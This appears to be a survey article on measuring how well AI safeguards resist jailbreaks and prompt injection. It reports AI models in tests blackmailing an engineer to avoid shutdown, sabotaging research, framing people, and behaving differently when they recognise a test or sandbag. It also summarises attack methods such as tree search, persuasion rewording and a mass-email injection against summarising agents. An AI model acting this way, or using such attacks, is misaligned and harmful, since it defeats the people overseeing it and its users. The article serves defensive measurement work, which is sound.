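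Earlier researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to a much faster, exponential fall. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of prompts in the test. Once the attacker has broken all the easier prompts, the average depends almost entirely on the hardest one, and the chance that a single prompt survives N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. When Biroli used smaller random subsets of the prompts, the change came after fewer attempts. The exponential phase is therefore a result of the benchmark's limited size, and a larger collection of requests would probably include harder ones that take more attempts to break.

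These results come from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, tested in English, with variations that did not depend on earlier responses. Biroli's theory does not cover attackers who learn from those responses. The absolute rates are also doubtful, because the main judge marked 4.4% of responses as unsafe while a stricter one marked 0.3%. Human readers agreed with only 14% of the main judge's flags, against 79% of the stricter judge's. The exponent also kept rising under the stricter judge, so the evidence for the shape of the curve is stronger than the evidence for the absolute rates.

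Judge errors matter more when attackers can retry, because false alarms accumulate just as real failures do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a perfectly safe model tested 100 times per request would appear to fail at least once on 63% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues sent harmful requests several times each without changing them. The attacks succeeded on 100% of requests according to keyword matching, 50% according to the Qwen3 judge, and about 42% according to the researchers' own informal reading. Repetition did work on many requests, but the keyword-matching rate was more than double the rate the researchers found by reading the responses.

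### Harmful answers behind a refusal

A tester can sometimes see that a refusal is fragile without collecting thousands of responses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a refusal is one of many replies it could have given. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, October 2026) estimates how likely a model was to give a harmful reply when the observed one was safe.

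They start from the request and follow at most the two most likely tokens at each of eight steps, which gives up to 256 openings. Another language model labels each opening as harmful or safe, and they add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. Branches outside this tree count as unknown.

Four open-weight models refused all 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding, for an attack success rate of 0%. Yet the probability of a harmful opening was 0.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.4% for two Qwen2.5 models and 21.1% for Mistral 7B. If each model's probability were the same for every request, ten random samples would include a harmful opening about 2% of the time for Llama and 91% of the time for Mistral. The real rates would be lower because the probability surely varies between requests, but the models clearly differed greatly despite their identical scores of 0%.

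An opening of eight tokens is less than a full sentence, and a model can start to comply and then stop. Kapoor and colleagues checked their estimates by wrapping 30 of the requests in 18 known jailbreaks and sampling 100 full responses to each of the 540 combinations. A separate classifier judged the responses. Combinations with a higher estimated probability of harm tended to produce more harmful responses, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match). The estimates can help a tester decide where to look first, but they can't replace a measured failure rate. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders often cannot get for commercial models.

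### Fixed and adaptive tests

Repeated sampling keeps the same approach, whereas an adaptive attacker adjusts it to the particular safeguard, usually by observing how the safeguard responds. Many evaluations instead use a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models, which is cheaper and easier to reproduce.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences against prompt injection. On Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

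Part of this increase may come from the design of the comparison. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks, which take more resources, ran on only 40 cases from a subset chosen as vulnerable. With 40 cases, each one changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, and taking the highest of several noisy rates tends to inflate the result. The increase is believable, but its size is uncertain.

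*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger gap in September. Its main tests used the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash and requests from one benchmark. Llama Guard 3 is a classifier that screens conversations, and SafeHarbor retrieves safety rules from a stored memory. X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo are automated adaptive attacks limited to a fixed number of queries per request.

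| Defence | Direct requests | Prepared attacks | X-Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 8.2% | 39.9% | 97.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 15.0% | 9.6% | 35.2% | 93.4% |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 17.8% |

Llama Guard 3 reduced the number of successful prepared attacks by about two thirds. It stopped a fifth of the otherwise successful attacks from X-Teaming and almost none from AutoDAN-Turbo, both of which are adaptive. No single multiplier would therefore convert the result for prepared attacks into the results for adaptive ones. The gap between them also depends on the model being guarded. When Llama Guard 3 guarded another model, Kimi K3, the two adaptive attacks succeeded only about 16% of the time.

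Le and colleagues' defence, in the last row, changes as attacks arrive. After each conversation, a judge model checks for harm, and the system turns any failure it finds into a written rule for later conversations. The 7.8% is therefore an average over a period in which early failures helped to prevent later ones, so the assumption of a fixed f(x) does not hold. The system cannot learn from failures that the judge misses, and in these experiments the judge used the same base model as the agent it protected.

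He and colleagues also trained a new defence, and each of their six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against it, so adaptive attacks do not always defeat a defence. But this result covers only the attackers who took part, and new defences call for particular caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

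### Three Claude models under four kinds of attack

The most detailed public comparison of recent Claude models is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. It tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Five language models from different companies judged the apparent successes, and a response counted as harmful if at least four agreed.

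Of the four attack families, tree search and iterative refinement adapt to the target's responses. Persuasion rewords a request once, with no feedback, and fixed templates apply the same transformations to every request. Each cell gives the success rate, with successes and attempts in brackets.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% (667 of 7,826) | 5.02% (393 of 7,826) | 8.75% (685 of 7,826) |
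| Iterative refinement | 7.66% (333 of 4,346) | 4.70% (177 of 3,766) | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% (235 of 7,826) | 0.42% (33 of 7,826) | 7.63% (597 of 7,826) |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% (80 of 46,956) | 0.04% (17 of 46,956) | Not run |
| Tree search and persuasion together | 5.76% (902 of 15,652) | 2.72% (426 of 15,652) | 8.19% (1,282 of 15,652) |

A tree search counts as one attempt here, no matter how many prompts it sends. The refinement runs covered only some of the subjects, and different ones for each model, so the results in that row can't be compared closely.

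Across all the attempts in the table, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.9% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. These rates are not directly comparable, because about 70% of the attempts against the two older models used fixed templates, which almost never worked and were not used against Fable 5.1. With all attempts included, the success rate against Fable 5.1 is nearly nine times the rate against Fable 5. Franco compares only tree search and persuasion, which reduces the ratio to three.

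Even that ratio combines two very different changes. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of tree search rose by a factor of 1.7, and that of persuasion by a factor of 18. The measured loss of robustness therefore depends on the mix of attacks in the test. The pooled figure of 8.19% gives the two families equal weight, but a real attacker could favor either one.

Franco also found that Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the attempts in the two families, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. The models still differed clearly under persuasion, which succeeded 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% of the time, respectively. An empty response gives the attacker no help, so the rates in the table remain the right measure of failure. But the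 rates among answered attempts suggest that Fable 5's advantage against tree search came mostly from returning empty responses, which it might also have done in some harmless conversations.

Pooling across subjects hides further differences. With tree search and persuasion attacks combined, the failure rate on cybersecurity requests was 9.2% for Opus 4.8 and 1.2% for the newer Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did much worse than Opus 4.8 on requests about psychological manipulation, failing 45.6% of the time, the highest rate for any subject in the study.

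The comparison has several weaknesses. Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so some of the apparent decline may reflect a better attacker. Nobody checked a large sample of the judgements by hand. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 reverses if one or two of the five judges are enough to count an attack as successful, although Fable 5 ranks as the most robust under every rule. The judges saw only responses that a first program had flagged, so they could not catch any failures it missed.

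Franco concludes that these models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. That seems too strong, because the best attack failed on more than 90% of requests and the tests did not include the system prompts, output filters and monitoring of a finished product. According to Anthropic, the outside firm that reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for a wide range of forbidden requests. An automated attacker from the testing company Gray Swan obtained useful information on 2 of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. These results fit Franco's low rate for cybersecurity, but they are not evidence about psychological manipulation, which the outside testers did not examine.

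### Making attempts costly

Defenders can reply that an attacker rarely gets a thousand attempts without consequences. A provider sees the failed attempts and can slow down, question or exclude the person making them. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes how a provider might flag users whose requests an input filter repeatedly blocks, then warn them, reduce their access or ban them. The provider can also use records of these attempts to find new weaknesses in its safeguards.

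Bans make it much harder for an attacker to succeed by trying repeatedly from one account. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1%, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability 10%. An account then lasts about ten attempts on average, and the chance of a success before the ban is about 1%. The attacker would need about 100 accounts to recover the 63% chance of success that 1,000 attempts would give without bans.

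The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to get another account. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* proposes identity checks, such as submitting a passport, for access to a model with dangerous biological knowledge. These checks would make it difficult to open multiple accounts and would make it possible to prosecute attackers. The paper also proposes charging perhaps five times the usual price to discourage unnecessary use.

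The speed of the provider's response also matters. Under its published rules for GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning when an organisation repeatedly triggers high risk thresholds. It withdraws access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. An automated attacker can make many attempts in that time, though the errors would presumably block some of them.

Limits on attempts help least when an attack works early. In Franco's study, 364 of the 670 tree-search successes against Fable 5.1 that could be traced to a specific step came at the first step, and persuasion needed no repetition. Limits are also weak against patchy safeguards, since one attacker can find a working input and share it with others, who then need only one attempt each. An attacker might also search on a similar open-weight model, where no provider is watching, and try only the most promising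 inputs on the target.

Account bans do almost nothing to stop prompt injection, because the attacker does not need an account with the AI provider. In an example from Anthropic, an attacker sends one email to a thousand inboxes, and it reaches every agent that summarises them. At a failure rate of 0.1% per inbox, the attack would succeed once on average, and the provider could respond only by banning the victim's account.

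## How well safeguards carry over to untested conditions

A provider can only ban people whose misuse it notices, and it often notices because a safeguard blocked something. Bans therefore depend partly on how well safeguards perform on kinds of input that nobody tested. The bounds on R(Q) describe the worst case, and a safeguard may do far better than its bound. Since late 2025, several researchers have measured how safeguards perform when the prompts, the subject, the task or the surrounding safeguards change.

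### Guard models on new prompts

Guard models are classifiers that label a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new prompts. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Young compared accuracy on the two sets for nine of the models, and all nine did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the published prompts, at 91.0%, and the largest drop, to 33.8% on the new ones.

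Accuracy is a misleading measure here because it also counts harmless prompts that a model correctly lets through. About 500 of the published prompts were harmless, but only ten of the new ones were. A guard model that blocks almost nothing will therefore score much lower on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young's separate totals for harmful and harmless prompts can be used to estimate how many harmful prompts each model caught. The estimates are ranges because a model could have judged anywhere from none to all ten of the harmless new prompts correctly. They are also approximate because Young's counts of harmless prompts do not quite add up.

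| Guard model | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, published | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

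LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by half, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so the drop came from the changed mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, going from catching nine in ten to about one in three. Young judges Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B the best at generalizing, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones.

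Young suspects that the published prompts were in the models' training data, known as contamination, but acknowledges that the results cannot prove it. The new prompts may simply be harder, and some of the labels are debatable. For example, one prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many harmless users might ask. Young also wrote the new prompts with framings that seemed likely to succeed, so a guard model's score on them does not predict its failure rate in ordinary use. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, which is small compared with the drop for Qwen3Guard-8B but large enough to leave the ranking on new prompts uncertain.

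Two guard models also sometimes answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of giving a verdict, and so produced harmful content themselves. A count of missed prompts would not show this failure, which occurred in 13.6% of Nemotron-Safety-8B's responses and 11.1% of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's.

### Subjects, providers and kinds of access

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures robustness by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and more than seven hours to break the later one, about 40 times as long. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

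That improvement did not extend to other subjects. In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who works on the Institute's jailbreak tests, said one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Among recent models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies said a model can look robust in its developer's system card because the developer tested the subject it had worked hardest to protect, and then produce harmful output for the public within days of release.

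The UK AI Security Institute gives two reasons why safeguards protect against some categories of misuse better than others. Developers often add a monitoring model built for a single category, which doesn't protect against the rest. Some categories also have few legitimate uses, so a developer can block them strictly without annoying many customers. Protection was uneven even within one category, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

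How well safeguards carry over also depends on the kind of access people have to the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its refusal training for little money and switch off any classifier that came with it. A failure rate measured through a company's own interface is therefore almost no guide to the same model's behavior once its weights are public.

Davies acknowledges that expert hours are a rough measure. The 10-minute break used an attack that was already public, so the time partly reflects what the testers happened to know. The evidence also comes from only a few unnamed models. But Franco's study of Fable 5.1, which used automated attacks and counted successes, also found very different failure rates for different subjects.

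### Training that carries over and training that does not

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so they depend on good behaviour carrying over from the situations they trained it on. It clearly failed to carry over in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, whose safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations with a user. In fictional tests where they worked as agents, with tools and a goal, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

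Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested ways to reduce misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4. They trained copies of the model on different kinds of data, then measured how often each copy misbehaved in situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
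| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows have nearly the same failure rate, but their improvement did not carry over equally to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit of situations unlike those in the tests. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice did best, although its training data had about a twenty-eighth as many tokens and contained no case of an AI facing a dilemma.

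The same thing happened with two models that Anthropic released. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them, had a rate of 0%. In situations far from the training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on similar cases. But models with almost equal failure rates in a test can behave very differently outside it, and a low rate is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere when the developer has trained the model on inputs like the test's.

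Other training data that looked nothing like the tests also helped. In another experiment, training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not involve blackmail.

Training aimed directly at benchmarks transferred well to other conditions in one study. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also reduced these failures on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

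This seems to conflict with the failure of narrow training in Claude Sonnet 4, but the two studies tested different kinds of transfer. Chen and colleagues looked for the same failure in a new setting, while the Anthropic audit also covered other kinds of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues' agents also had to improve several benchmarks at once, with three for privacy violations, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). A trick that worked on only one benchmark would have improved their results little, which may have pushed the agents towards broader fixes.

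Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is less hopeful about transfer in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A result from Kutasov and colleagues fits this view. When they gave the AI in one sabotage test a name other than Claude and changed nothing else, the model misbehaved considerably more often.

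### Models that recognise a test

Deployment always changes at least one condition, because the model is no longer being tested. If a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better as a result, the measured failure rate will be too low, no matter how varied the test inputs are.

Let q be the share of test inputs that the model recognises as a test, a its failure rate on those inputs, and b its failure rate on the rest. The test then measures

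R(P) = q · a + (1 − q) · b.

Suppose the model never mistakes real requests for tests, and these requests otherwise resemble the test inputs. Its failure rate in use is then b, the rate at which it fails on inputs it doesn't recognise as tests. If it never fails on inputs it does recognise as tests, b equals R(P)/(1 − q), where R(P) is the measured failure rate and q is the share of test inputs it recognises. A measured rate of 0.1% would then mean a true rate of 1% if the model recognised 90% of the test inputs, and 10% if it recognised 99%.

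There is some evidence that models do this. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide a dangerous ability. It found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, but in a few cases models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently. These were mostly tests of ability, and "a few cases" is too vague to give a value for q in a test of safeguards.

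The search also relied on what models wrote, so it would have missed a model that recognised a test without mentioning it. Such misses are becoming more likely. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If these models do not mention being tested, that is therefore weaker evidence that they did not recognise the test than it was for their predecessors.

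An alternative is to read the model's internal activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a particular state. The UK AI Security Institute found that probes detected instructed sandbagging well in small models, on both easy and difficult tasks, but less accurately in a larger model that was using tools. Probes also may not detect unfamiliar forms of sandbagging, since developers can train them only on examples they already know about.

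Recognising a test could also make a model fail more often than it would in real use. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4 treated some of their scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. A model that believed the same situation was real might behave better. To correct a measured failure rate, a tester would need to know how often the model recognises tests and whether this makes it behave better or worse.

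### Layers that fail together

Developers often add more safeguards when they doubt that one is enough. As with redundant software, the gain depends on whether the failures are independent. If three safeguards each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, all three fail on one input in a million. But if 0.5% of inputs defeat all three, the combined failure rate is at least 0.5%.

For two layers with failure rates p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs, the chance that both fail is

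p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if both layers fail on exactly the same inputs. With two layers at 1% and a correlation of 0.5, the combined rate is about 0.5%, some fifty times what independence would give.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured such correlations in August. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, and ran an adaptive attack on each separately, using 100 harmful requests. One safeguard, a guard model, let through only 3% of attacks. Each of the other six let through 65% to 75%, compared with 74% when there was no safeguard.

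Among those six, the correlation between any two ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard in place had a correlation of 0.620, and no pair exceeded that by more than the noise in the measurement, so these correlations alone don't show that the safeguards have similar blind spots. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, with or without a safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for this difficulty, 71% of the average correlation disappeared.

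Whatever the source of the correlation, someone who relies on the layers faces about the same rate of joint failure. Multiplying the failure rates of the six weaker safeguards, which assumes they fail independently, gives a combined rate of about 14%. When the six were tested separately, all of them failed on the same 47% of requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six as a single system, the rate was 57%, which is lower than the 65% for the best of the six alone but four times the rate expected under independence. The 47% figure accounted for overlapping failures but was still too low, because the layers affected one another once combined and the attacker could adapt to the whole system.

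The guard model stopped nearly every attack of one kind and seemed to be the only layer worth keeping, but it made little measurable difference against a different attack. In that attack, Alotaibi and Ahmed had a language model read the target's replies and rewrite its own prompts. It used about a thirtieth of the search effort and succeeded only 22% of the time against the undefended model, compared with 19% against the guard model. They point out that 81% of the attempts against the guard model still failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard.

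Low error rates on harmless requests also failed to carry over. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of the probes to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark. All seven layers together refused 83% of those prompts, although only 60% were refused by at least one layer when each ran alone. A developer who added layers until attacks rarely succeeded could end up with a product that few people would use.

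These percentages should not be applied to current commercial systems, because the target models were small and old, each attack was a single message, and most of the safeguards barely worked. On Llama 2, a more cautious model, the attack succeeded too rarely to estimate the correlations reliably. The six layers together still failed 6.3% of the time, compared with the 1.3% expected from their separate results.

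Training methods can also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven methods of making AI systems safe against seven conditions in which they might fail. Three fit easily into current practice: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. These three share almost all of their potential failures. All of them could fail, for example, if a model pretended to be aligned from early in its training, or if judging an answer were about as hard as producing it.

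Dung and Mai suggest combining methods with different weaknesses, such as debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending. Representation engineering changes the internal activations linked to traits such as dishonesty, and does not depend on anyone being able to judge answers. Together, the two methods would cover most of the seven conditions. But Dung and Mai think both could still fail if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations, as could every other method they considered except a proposal for AI systems that answer questions but have no goals. Their comparison is theoretical and they call it exploratory, so researchers can use it to choose which combinations to test, but not to estimate how often any of them would fail.

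### What predicts good transfer

The UK AI Security Institute found only a slight positive relationship between models' capability and their resistance to attack. It used data from a public competition in which people attacked many models, and compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The Institute attributes most of the differences in resistance to how much effort developers put into their defences. Greater capability therefore does not ensure that a new model is as robust as an older, weaker one.

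Stable performance under superficial changes is not a reliable sign of robustness either. Young tested five of the guard models with seven different instruction templates. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, which Young took as evidence that it understood harm in general. Yet this model had the largest drop in accuracy on new prompts. A developer who varied only the templates would have seen good results and wrongly concluded that the model could also handle new kinds of request.

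Varied training data has better support. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to a set of ordinary chats containing harmful requests. The requests stayed the same and the tools were never needed. Including this data in training made the model improve slightly but significantly faster on tests where it acted as an agent. The quality of the example answers mattered more. An AI had rewritten each answer in the advice data to follow Anthropic's constitution more closely. The model misbehaved in about 1% of cases with this rewriting and 19% without it. These experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

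The evidence is most limited for the systems most people use. Young left out commercial classifiers because their terms of service restrict this kind of testing, and used only single English prompts. The Institute tests commercial systems but publishes few details about them. All of these studies also compare one test with another, so none measures how much a failure rate changes between a test and ordinary use. A provider could measure this by publishing a forecast of the failure rate before release and then grading a random sample of real conversations. For rare failures, the sample would have to be large and the grading very accurate.

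## Ways to measure the range of conditions a safeguard covers

Until providers publish comparisons between their tests and ordinary use, developers have to judge from test results how wide a range of conditions a safeguard covers. The average failure rate is not enough, because one safeguard can cover a much wider range than another with the same average.

### Two safeguards with the same average

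A test might cover ten conditions, such as ten languages, where nine make up 11% of the inputs each and the tenth makes up 1%. Safeguard A fails on 1% of inputs in every condition. Safeguard B never fails in the nine common conditions and always fails in the tenth. B's expected failure rate is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 1%, the same as A's.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate in the test | 1% | 1% |
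| Conditions with a failure rate below 2% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Conditions with a failure rate below 0.5% | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Failure rate in the worst condition | 1% | 100% |
| Failure rate if the tenth condition grows to 30% of use | 1% | 30% |

The earlier bounds on R(Q) use only the average and the size of the shift, so they allow a rate of 30% for both safeguards after this shift. To tell A from B, a tester needs the failure rate r_c in each condition c.

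### The share of conditions below a limit

The simplest measure of breadth is a count. With m conditions and a limit t, it is

breadth(t) = (number of conditions with r_c < t) / m.

The tester needs a list of conditions, a limit on the failure rate and enough tests in every condition. By the 3/n rule, about 150 tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate in one condition is below 2%, so ten conditions need about 1,500 tests. The tests also have to be spread evenly across the conditions, because in the mix above, 1,000 inputs would include only ten from the tenth condition. Safeguards close to the limit need many more tests, because one that fails 1% of the time would pass all 150 tests only 22% of the time.

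Some researchers already publish results separately for each condition. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) gives results for five models in four Indian languages under six persuasion techniques, or 24 combinations per model, and reports large differences between them. It also records hints and partial compliance separately from fully harmful answers, so a tester would have to decide which of these count as failures before counting the conditions a safeguard covers.

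Changing the failure-rate limit can reverse the ranking of two safeguards. Safeguard A covers more conditions than B at a limit of 2%, but none at 0.5%, where B still covers nine. At either limit, a condition with a 3% failure rate also counts the same as one with a 100% failure rate.

A more serious weakness is that the score depends on how the tester divides the conditions. Suppose the ten conditions are languages, and the tester splits the tenth into ten dialects. B fails in all of them, so its score falls from 9 of 10 to 9 of 19, or 47%, although B hasn't changed. If the tester instead splits each of the other nine languages into ten dialects, and B works in all of them, its score rises to 90 of 91, or 99%. A developer could therefore raise a safeguard's score by subdividing the conditions in which it works.

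Weighting each condition by its share of the test removes this effect, and B then covers 99% under any of these divisions. But the weights are the frequencies in P, so B's weighted score falls to 70% when the tenth condition grows to 30% of use. A later section discusses whether weighting turns breadth into just another probability. A more modest remedy is to fix the list of conditions before the test, so that a developer can't choose a flattering division after seeing the results.

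### The worst condition and the worst group

The worst-case failure rate is the highest r_c on the list. Calculating it requires no limit or weights. Splitting a condition can never lower it, because at least one part must have a failure rate as high as the whole. Merging conditions can lower it. If the tester combined B's tenth condition with one of the other nine, the merged condition would make up 12% of the test and have a failure rate of 8.3%, which would replace 100% as B's worst case.

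Chance tends to push the worst observed failure rate above the true worst rate. Safeguard A has a true rate of 1% in every condition, but a tester who ran 100 tests in each of ten conditions would record a worst rate of 3% or more 56% of the time. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of medical prediction models, reports that small patient groups gave imprecise estimates. It also raises a problem of definition, since the best achievable performance differs between groups. The best achievable failure rate for a safeguard probably differs between conditions too. Harmful and legitimate cybersecurity requests can look alike, so a developer may be unable to reduce failures there as far as elsewhere without refusing many legitimate users. The worst rate may then identify the hardest condition but give little information about how well the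 developer built the safeguard.

A tester who doesn't know which conditions matter can search for the worst group of a given size. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, start from a set of features Z that may define a group, such as a user's age or the length of a prompt. Let μ(Z) be the failure rate among inputs with those features. For a minimum group size α, their measure is

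W_α = the highest average of μ(Z) over all groups that make up at least a share α of P.

To calculate W_α, the tester ranks inputs by μ(Z) and averages μ(Z) over the worst share α. In finance, this standard measure of risk is called conditional value-at-risk. If Z is the condition, W_α for safeguard A is 1% at every α. For B, it is 10% when α is 10% and 100% when α is 1%. These are the highest values possible for B's average failure rate, since they reach the bound R(P)/w from the earlier section on distribution shift.

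The tester can also set an acceptable failure rate and find the smallest group size at which W_α stays within it. For B, with a limit of 2%, that size is 50% of the test. B's failure rate is at most 2% on any group that makes up at least half the test, but it is higher on some smaller groups.

The result depends on the choice of Z. In an example about doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues show that a model's errors vary much more between groups when they divide patients by age and race together than by either alone. Z could even identify every single input. If A's failures all came from inputs on which it always failed, those inputs would form a group making up 1% of the test with a failure rate of 100%, and A would score the same as B. The measure is useful only when Z describes something that could plausibly become more common.

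There is some evidence that worst-case estimates made with data from one site predict results at another. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) examined a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors at the hospital that supplied the data ordered a particular lab test for 11% of patients. The researchers estimated how accurate the model would be if doctors changed their ordering habits while the mix of patients stayed the same. At a second hospital, where doctors ordered the test for 23% of patients, the model's accuracy was close to the worst-case estimate for a group with that ordering rate. This was a single comparison, and the researchers needed the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the right group size.

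Li and colleagues later argued that the proof behind this method contains errors and that its estimates are biased, contrary to the original claim, and they derived a corrected method. The disagreement is about how to estimate the worst-case rate and its margin of error, and it does not affect the definition. The limitation that Subbaswamy and colleagues themselves emphasise also remains. Data from an emergency department cannot show how a model would perform in an intensive care unit, where different things happen.

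Developers can also use worst-case distributions to improve a system, an approach known as distributionally robust optimization. In *DRO-InstructZero*, Li (2025) used this approach to choose language-model instructions that would keep working on tasks such as translation and debugging when the inputs changed. It is unclear whether it would help with safeguards. In the 2021 medical study, no approach consistently improved worst-case performance over ordinary training.

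### The largest shift a safeguard tolerates

Worst-group testing fixes the size of a shift and asks how bad the failure rate could become. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, reverse this. They fix an unacceptable failure rate t and look for the smallest shift that reaches it:

I_t(P) = the smallest D(Q‖P) among distributions Q with R(Q) ≥ t.

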